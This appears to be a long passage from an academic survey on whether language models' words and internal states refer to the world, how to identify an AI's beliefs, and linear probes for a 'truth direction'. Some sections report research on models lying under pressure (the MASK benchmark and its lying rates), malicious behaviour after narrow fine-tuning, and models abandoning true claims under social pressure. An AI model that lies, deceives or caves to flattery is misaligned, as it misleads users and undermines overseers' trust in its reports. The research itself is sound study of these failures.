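Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the premise that a model's data are mere forms. The words in the data have histories that may connect them to things, even if the model has no information about those histories. They are applying externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

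In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantive thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same letters would say nothing about anyone. Luke, unlike the ants, refers to Peano because he belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Speakers also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

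If a model belongs to such a community, its word "Sydney" refers to Sydney, and its sentence about the capital is false. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong. Membership may require an intention to use words as the community does, but this would be very undemanding, since young children have that intention without being able to explain what reference is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name's history doesn't make it refer to the emperor when that person uses it for the pet. Something about the speaker has to connect the present use with the past one.

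Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He learns to write things like "Get me out of here!", and most people would say that his words refer to the world outside. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to see or touch things to refer to them. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and we naturally assume he has the intentions that critics say models lack.

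Other accounts try to do without intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's name refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, so a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend the idea that even new sentences from a model can inherit meaning from human writing, somewhat as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, which suggests that models don't respond to meaning as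 such. Externalists can accept this case, because they already hold that two speakers can be the same internally and still refer to different things.

These arguments are about a model's words, but the internal state that produces the words may represent something else. A photocopy of a faulty atlas can be wrong about Australia even though the photocopier has no beliefs. Similarly, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could be a false sentence about Australia even if the model's internal state were only an accurate record of how people write.

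### Reference for inner states

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the inner states. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and they ask how a vector could be about something in the world instead of merely being related to other vectors. They compare the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Part of the confusion, they argue, comes from using the word "grounding" for five different things:

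- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "dog" to "pet".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers achieve when they settle on a shared understanding in conversation.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to entries in a store of facts.

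Only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. For example, an image of a dog inside the system would itself need something to make it an image of a dog.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about what it refers to, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the first condition, since the people who wrote their training text had contact with the world. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet our thoughts are still about uranium. Williams is less sure, because people often write about absent, imaginary or future things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that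 a coconut is nearby.

The requirement about selection is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training from feedback to argue that it can be met. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the truer one. Training then keeps inner states that help the model give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the world. If a model trained this way still named Sydney as Australia's capital, the state behind that answer would misrepresent Australia.

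Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively minor final stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training produced most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that what a system can do is a separate matter from whether its states are about anything, since a simple animal can have states about the world and an impressive machine might have none.

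Their view has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose a model that had only been pre-trained had, by chance, the same weights as a model that had also been trained on feedback. Its states would lack whatever reference the feedback gave the other model's states. Both models could answer "Sydney" for the same internal reasons, and perhaps only the model trained on feedback would have a false belief about Australia.

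Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that pre-training can sometimes be enough to make a model's states about the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can sometimes predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing wordings. The Othello network seems to track the board in this way. But the rules of Othello tie moves to the state of the board much more closely than ordinary writing is tied to the facts, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to be enough only in limited domains.

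### The raters' beliefs

The judges in that example prefer true answers, but real judges can only prefer answers they believe are true. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, training would reward "Sydney" and discourage "Canberra".

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same family of theories to reach a different conclusion. It argues that after pre-training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training shifts them toward representing human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the model gets its connection to the world only from the people who rate its answers. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to find food and escape danger, and is less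 convincing for systems selected in training for using language well.

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that human opinion only connects the model's states to the world. Developers ask for ratings because raters are usually right, and they may dismiss raters who are often wrong. But the human simulator in the vault example would pass the same training. As with the frog's visual state, the history of selection is consistent with two contents, here the world and human opinion, and people disagree about which one it favors. The difference matters most for questions on which people need a model to give more accurate answers than they could.

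*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand a subject without having states about the world. A model might then be competent in geography even if all its states were about people's beliefs about geography.

### Which match explains success

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take the most confident view that a model's inner states are about the world. They test models against several leading theories of representation and conclude that there is strong evidence that activations refer to things and can be true or false of the world. Probes show that activations carry information about the world, and research on world models shows that the structure of activations matches the structure of the world. They also reject the objections that a model with only text as input can't represent anything beyond text, and that it was never trained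 to represent the world.

This evidence doesn't rule out the rival readings, though, because a state that matches the map will usually also match how people write about cities. Williams therefore also requires that the model's computation respond to the matching relations among its internal states, and that their match with the world help explain why the model succeeds.

There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when models answer questions about capitals, they add a vector that turns a country into its capital. The vector from a question about Poland could also turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu" when the researchers added it elsewhere, although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

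The problem for the requirement about success is that this inner relation could match either countries and their capitals or words that often occur together. These differ for Australia and Nigeria, which are often mentioned with Sydney and Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them to fit the common word pairs instead, and comparing how much each change helps. For a model with only pre-training, helping means predicting text better, while for one that people have also trained to give truthful answers, it means giving more true answers.

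Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test on two models. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, the models got worse at naming its country. But they didn't do the same with the patterns in text, and they scored the models on geography, although training had rewarded only prediction.

Williams's test could find states about the world even in a model trained only to predict text. Suppose the model is continuing a story whose narrator is bad at geography. It might correctly represent Australia's capital as Canberra, then write "Sydney" because that is a likely mistake. Another model might write "Sydney" just because the word often appears with the words around it. The position that such models represent only words is therefore about their mechanisms, and experiments could refute it.

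### After training on checkable tasks

Suppose developers then train the text-only model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model writes code, the program runs it, and the model gets a reward if the code passes a set of tests.

Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the working Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. This is almost exactly the situation of a language model before it is trained with rewards for passing tests. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Rewards for passing tests provide information about that function, so the premise that the model learns from form alone no longer holds for code.

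A model trained on code tests also learns more than how to match text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best reason for denying that a model has beliefs about anything other than text was the premise that it only ever learns to match text. Nor does this training support the argument that a model's states are about human belief because it learns from human ratings. People write the tests, but whether the code passes depends on what it does when it runs, so code that every expert expects to work can still fail.

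The answer "Sydney" is different because a program can't check the capital of Australia by running anything. It has to compare the model's answer with an answer key, and if the author of the key wrote "Sydney", the model will learn to say "Sydney". For questions like this, the view that the model's states are about human opinion remains as plausible as before. Success with code also doesn't automatically change what the model's states about geography represent. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, each state gets its function from its own history, so a model could have some states about what programs do and others that are still only about words.

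### With a camera or live tools

An octopus with a camera on A's island could see coconuts and learn which things A calls by that name, so it would no longer have access only to form. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that cameras or robot bodies are enough for reference. The model CLIP learns from pictures as well as words, but its training rewards only matching pictures with captions, so they doubt that it meets their condition about selection. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so in their view its states gain no new reference from the robot's body.

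Coelho Mollo and Millière judge models such as RT-2 differently, because developers train them to turn images and instructions into successful actions. In a more recent essay, they say the same of newer robot models from Google and the company Physical Intelligence. Training keeps some of these models' inner states because those states help the robot achieve a particular result in the world.

A search tool can correct a model's answer without changing what the state in its weights is about. An agent that can search the web may find an Australian government page and answer "Canberra", while the old state still favors "Sydney". But suppose the agent's job is to send parcels to foreign embassies, and developers train it on whether the parcels arrive. Parcels for embassies in Canberra will come back if the agent sends them to Sydney, even if every rater and everyone who writes an answer key believes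 that Sydney is the capital. This training depends on where the embassies are, so the premise that training follows human opinion fails for the Sydney state itself. "Sydney" is then an error about the world, whether the state is about which city is the capital or only about where the embassies are.

An agent like this can also name previously unnamed things, which Lederman and Mahowald consider a serious problem for comparing models to photocopiers. Suppose our warehouse robot runs on a language model, finds a crate without a label, records it as "Crate X" and later uses that name to send another robot to it. The name can't inherit its reference from human writing, because no human has used it for that crate. The robot also uses the name because of a state that its camera formed in response to the crate, which comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an intention. All three cases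 are consistent with their premise that meaning requires intentions, but the premise that language models have no intentions is much harder to defend for this robot.

Agents also make it less clear which part of the system has the state we are judging. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole system of model, memory and tools. The parcel agent might have weights that favor "Sydney" and notes from a web search that give "Canberra", and address the parcel to Canberra. Whether it has a false belief about Australia's capital then depends on which of these states is its belief.

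## Which state of an AI counts as its belief

Researchers have two main ways to decide which of the parcel agent's states is its belief. Some look inside a system for a state that functions as a belief. Others look only at the system's behavior and attribute whatever beliefs would best explain that behavior.

### Looking inside

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a language model's internal states because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't suit language models. To learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read all of a model's activations, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

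Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an inner state that marks claims as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state mostly marks true claims as true and false claims as false.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim doesn't change its mark. The state also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
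- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way whether the claim is about cities, plants or numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. But researchers can test for it only with settled, unambiguous claims, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A state that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would pass the test. The human simulator in the diamond vault would pass for the same reason. One set of probes scored over 80 percent on common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent once the test included sentences with "not".

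Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But a set of claims can be coherent and false, which is the problem that the two-robot example raises for the coherence theory of truth. A state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would be as coherent as one that tracked what is true in ours.

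Uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth using different states for different subjects, and would then have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity also doesn't guarantee that a state is a belief, since a state that tracked popular opinion could work the same way for every subject.

To test whether a model uses a state, researchers change that state and look for a change in the output, as they did with the Othello network. Suppose it is raining, and a model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. The test is harder to interpret when we don't know what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much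 as one that aims to inform, but the two will write different things.

A state can also guide a model's answer without being what the model takes to be true. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define beliefs by how they guide behavior, not by whether they are true. They told models that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. To measure how strongly each city figured in a model's reasoning, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model, prompted that run to describe them, and checked which cities the descriptions mentioned. They scored the difference between the two cities from −1 (only New York) to 1 (only Paris).

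When researchers asked Google's Gemma model questions such as what the capital of France is, the median score was 0.45 in favor of the true answer. When they added a false answer, such as New York, and told the model to treat the user as authoritative, the median was 0.49 in favor of the false one. Strengthening one candidate answer in the activations of the tested models made them give that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases. So the models use these states, but a model that follows an instruction to defer to the user need not believe that New York is the capital of France. A quiz contestant playing along with the host's mistake would also have New York in mind without believing it. To tell belief from playing along, we would also need to check coherence, for example by asking which city the French parliament meets in.

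### Could a system turn out to be mostly wrong?

The accuracy criterion looks circular. We wanted to identify an AI's beliefs so that we could check whether they are true. If a state has to be mostly true to count as a belief, we have partly answered that question in advance, and a system that was wrong about nearly everything would count as having no beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer with the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we can interpret a stranger. If we don't know a stranger's language, we have to assume something about what she believes to work out what her words mean. We start by assuming that she is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. Once we understand her words, we can discover that she is wrong about less obvious matters, such as monetary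 policy.

The same method can uncover an AI's mistakes. Researchers might find a state that correctly marks Paris, Rome and Tokyo as capitals, then find that it also marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. They could then move to a subject where most of the state's marks are wrong. This step depends on uniformity, meaning that the state plays the same role in the new subject as in the old one.

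Charity still needs some accurate entries to start from. If a technician swapped the robot's camera cables yesterday, its older entries are accurate. A model trained from the start on systematically false text might have none. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a model could have beliefs that are not at all accurate, and that we might do better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given its data. Lewis's version of charity does this by attributing to people the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. For ordinary models, Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test than reasonableness. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

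The circularity objection is therefore a good reason not to include accuracy in the definition of belief, but it only slightly weakens the case for using accuracy to find beliefs in systems that already perform well.

### Inferring a belief from behavior

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that makes sense in light of them. Daniel Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), says that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, the system doesn't need any single inner state that researchers could find with a probe.

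An interpreter needs a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, statements and choices should fit together, because some set of beliefs will fit any behavior. For example, a robot that drives to an empty shelf might believe that the crate is elsewhere and want to avoid it. Wilder points out in an essay on the psychology of language models that being predictable isn't enough for a system to count as having beliefs either. We can predict a clock without attributing beliefs to it.

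In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models against such a standard. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, each with one unknown that was either true or false:

- Does a patient described in a US health survey have chronic kidney disease?
- Is a certain player a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify secret enemies?
- In a social science experiment, did people in condition A have a higher average result than people in condition B?

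Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three were about probability: one called for a number, one for a range, and one for a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these did so without mentioning stakes, and the other 12 presented four sets of stakes in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as a bet, and as a description of how bad each of the two possible errors would be.

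Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* equal to 2, 4, 9 or 19, the threshold is 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 percent. An agent that acts consistently on a credence should therefore decide the same way whether it is offered a bet at 9 to 1, given a threshold of 10 percent, or told that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless screening.

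Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers to one case. For each yes-or-no question *j*, they related *z* to the probability *P* of a "yes" by

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* log(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

The numbers α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* can differ between questions but are the same for every case. Because β*ⱼ* is positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. To put *z* on a probability scale, they assumed that the numerical probabilities a model reports vary around *z*. This lets them interpret *z* as the model's credence.

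On new cases, the researchers estimated *z* from the model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. The formula still predicted well (an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8) for a domain or a way of presenting the stakes that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

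Less capable models were much harder to predict. They also tended to require a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities.

These results are good evidence that a capable model's answers about a case are consistent with each other. But the questions in each case are about a single player, so they don't test whether the model's credences are consistent across players. In a game with two werewolves, for example, its credences that each player is a werewolf should add up to 2.

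The results also don't show that the credences are accurate, because Smolin and Wilder fitted *z* without using the facts about who was ill. A model could have a credence of 0.9 in disease for healthy patients and 0.1 for sick ones. If it bet and screened accordingly, *z* would predict its answers just as well. In a separate check, the researchers used the diagnoses to test whether a model's decisions contained information about the outcome that *z* left out. The decisions of highly capable models contained very little, but the model with reversed credences could pass this check too. Only comparing *z* with the diagnoses would reveal its error. One advantage of the behavioral method over the accuracy criterion is that it can identify a system's beliefs even if they are mostly false.

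### Quasi-beliefs

Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to set that dispute aside. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates this as the meaning of "quasi-belief". A programmer can then ask whether a coding assistant quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux or for Windows without first settling whether the assistant has a mind.

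Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Questions about minds may require this, but a quasi-belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is false either way. The ELIZA example mostly shows that some interpretations attribute quasi-states too easily. A test like Smolin and Wilder's would help, since no credence about a patient's kidneys would predict ELIZA's stock replies.

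### The model, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot tells one user that a player is probably a werewolf and tells another that the same player probably isn't, we need to know whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for the believer in *Where is the Mind?* One is the trained model, meaning the weights that all conversations share. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

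That makes the individual conversation a more attractive candidate for the believer. Chalmers identifies the believer with a thread of conversation, which can continue even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin would count a new believer after the switch. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", its activations already represented "rabbit" before it began the next line. If another model took over at that point, it would receive the words written so far but not those activations, so it would have to compute its own and might choose a different rhyme. Its beliefs about what it had read could also differ from the first model's.

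Smolin and Wilder measured how far credences vary between runs of the same model. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain. They asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a further test, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than they predicted answers that followed a different one. But answers from different pieces of reasoning still helped predict each other, so the runs had a good deal in common.

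When a belief depends on reasoning, attributing it to a run is more precise than attributing it to the model. If one run ends with a credence of 0.7 that a player is a werewolf and another ends with 0.3, and the player is a werewolf, the first run is closer to the truth. A credence of 0.5 for the model would only be an average of the two. Runs should rarely disagree about facts that the model learned thoroughly in training, such as the capital of France, so speaking of "the model's belief" does little harm there.

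The remaining candidate is a persona, a stable character with its own traits and outlook. Developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but the models can still play other characters. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, made a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. In another study, researchers had models play 275 roles. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the differences between the roles' average activations. This suggests that characters depend on an organized structure inside the model and are more than temporary acts.

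If beliefs belong to personas, a model playing a flat-earther may be honest when it writes that the Earth is flat, and the model playing a publicist may have been honest when it denied the conviction. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a model's internal representations of "true" and "false" change with the persona, which makes it harder to argue that the model has one set of beliefs across all its roles. The branching test doesn't address this question, because Smolin and Wilder didn't ask the models to play different characters.

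### False beliefs and lies

The MASK benchmark relies on there being a belief for a statement made under pressure to contradict. One example from Ren and colleagues is the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The rate was 11.4 percent, so the possible results are:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | True belief, honest statement |
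| Above 5% | Not above 5% | True belief, lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | False belief, honest statement |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | False belief, lie that happens to be true |

People wrote about 1,500 scenarios in six categories for the benchmark. Some scenarios push a model to invent statistics, others to repeat an earlier falsehood or finish a misleading draft. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one category in which private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to mislead the user. The benchmark's designers assume that the model believes those facts, without asking it whether it does.

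Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. No leading model stated its belief plainly in more than 46 percent of cases. In the rest, the models lied, evaded the question or had no stable belief. Yet the most capable models' beliefs were generally accurate more than 70 percent of the time, so judging these models by their statements under pressure would greatly underestimate how much they got right.

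Ren and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o would admit to lying. After each answer, they removed the pressure and asked whether the answer was true. With evasive answers excluded, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of cases. This supports the method if the believer is the model or the assistant it normally plays. It gives less support if the believer is the persona, because the follow-up question takes the model out of the role in which it made the statement.

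### Giving up a belief under pressure

MASK excludes prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because such prompts might change what the model believes. Ordinary conversation mixes pressure with argument, and a model that starts out right may end up agreeing with something false.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, used the models' earlier concessions against them, and argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, but they offered no evidence against the claims. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

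Every model gave way at some point. DeepSeek's reasoning model declared the Earth flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some of the newer models held out much longer and rejected the appeals to friendship, but still gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything. None of the models gave the obvious reply that it couldn't answer the argument but 2 + 2 is still 4.

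The test was demanding. The published results cover 20 successive challenges in each conversation, and a model counted as giving way to a challenge if it did so in at least one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues didn't try the same script on people, so the results don't show that models are less steadfast than humans.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tested six models with misinformation about general facts, medicine and social bias. When the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, changed its stated belief, it did so after the first persuasive message 82.5 percent of the time. Asking models how confident they were made them change their stated beliefs sooner. Training on examples of persuasion made GPT-4o-mini resist in 98.6 percent of cases and raised Mistral 7B's resistance rate from 35.7 to 79.3 percent, but the Llama models still resisted in less than 14 percent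 of cases.

A belief can be real without being permanent, though some philosophers would take such results to show that models have no beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this argument the robustness strategy, which casts doubt on a model's apparent mental states by showing that the behavior behind them breaks down in new conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave stability over time out of their four criteria, though they suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation. Chalmers holds that a core of consistent behavior is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model lacks them in areas where it is inconsistent.

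When a model that began by defending a round Earth writes "The Earth is flat", it may have acquired a false belief, or it may still believe that the Earth is round and be humoring the user. It may also have slipped into another persona, or never have had a settled belief. Its later statements only partly help to distinguish these cases. After GPT-4o gave in to the user, it explained that ships "recede into distance" instead of dropping below the horizon. That is consistent with a new belief that has begun to affect others, but a model playing along would write the same thing. Sokol and colleagues propose examining a model's internal representation of the claim when it gives in. If the representation still marked "the Earth is round" as true, that would be a reason to call the statement false and the belief correct.

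## Whether language models carry an internal mark of truth

To find out whether a model that writes "The Earth is flat" has really changed its belief, researchers would need to find the internal state that marks claims as true and know how to read it. Many think such a mark exists and has a simple form. A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the truth-direction hypothesis, true statements lie further along a certain direction in this space than false ones, whatever they are about.

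A linear probe looks for that direction. Researchers give the model statements that they have labeled true or false, and usually record the activations at the last token. Information moves only forward through a text, so only the last token can reflect the whole statement. If **h** is the list of activations for one statement and **μ** is the average list for all the training statements, the probe computes

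p(true) = σ(**w** · (**h** − **μ**)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For example, with only two activations, **w** = (2, −1) and **h** − **μ** = (1, 0.5) give a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts **w**, but not the language model, until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as possible. The resulting **w** is the truth direction.

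*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model trained to predict text might mark truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict the rest of a passage better if it tracks whether the passage has been accurate so far. In the paper, a one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this pattern memorized individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions.

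### The early claims

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on a model from Facebook, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check whether what it had found applied across topics. The probes did well on the topics they had not been trained on.

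Collin Burns and colleagues had already found a method that needs no labels. They paired each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and trained a probe to keep this penalty low:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 receive only 0.01. The method often classified more than 80 percent of statements correctly, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. Its accuracy was only 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

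In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly, as a direction in their activations. Their simplest probe finds this direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The probe often worked on new kinds of statement too, and experiments that changed the activations suggested that the models use this direction.

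### Sentences with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the first two methods on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got only 37 to 41 percent right, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 percent.

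The probes trained without labels scored 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to output nearly 1 for sentences without "not" and nearly 0 for sentences with it, which keeps the penalty low regardless of which sentences are true.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the first failure in 2024. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. They modeled the activations as

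**h** = **μ** + τ**t**_G + τp**t**_P,

where **μ** is now the average for statements of the same kind, **t**_G is a general truth direction, and **t**_P is a direction whose meaning reverses in negated sentences. If a probe learns only from sentences without "not", p is always 1 and it finds the combined direction **t**_G + **t**_P. On negated sentences, its reading is then proportional to

τ(**t**_G + **t**_P) · (**t**_G − **t**_P) = τ(|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²).

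The probe is right about negated sentences if **t**_G is longer and exactly wrong if **t**_P is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe trained on plain sentences can fail on negated ones at some layers of a model and work at others. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on plain sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

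The relative importance of the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, **t**_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and **t**_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers **t**_G accounted for more than **t**_P. One explanation is that the early layers represent only that "Paris" and "France" go together. Both an affirmative sentence about them and the false sentence "Paris is not in France" would then look true.

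### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks in all, to see how far a truth direction extends beyond single facts:

| Statement | Example | Where a probe trained on the task begins to work |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, with or without "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
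| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among five or six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers |
| Sums with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, and poorly for the longer sums |

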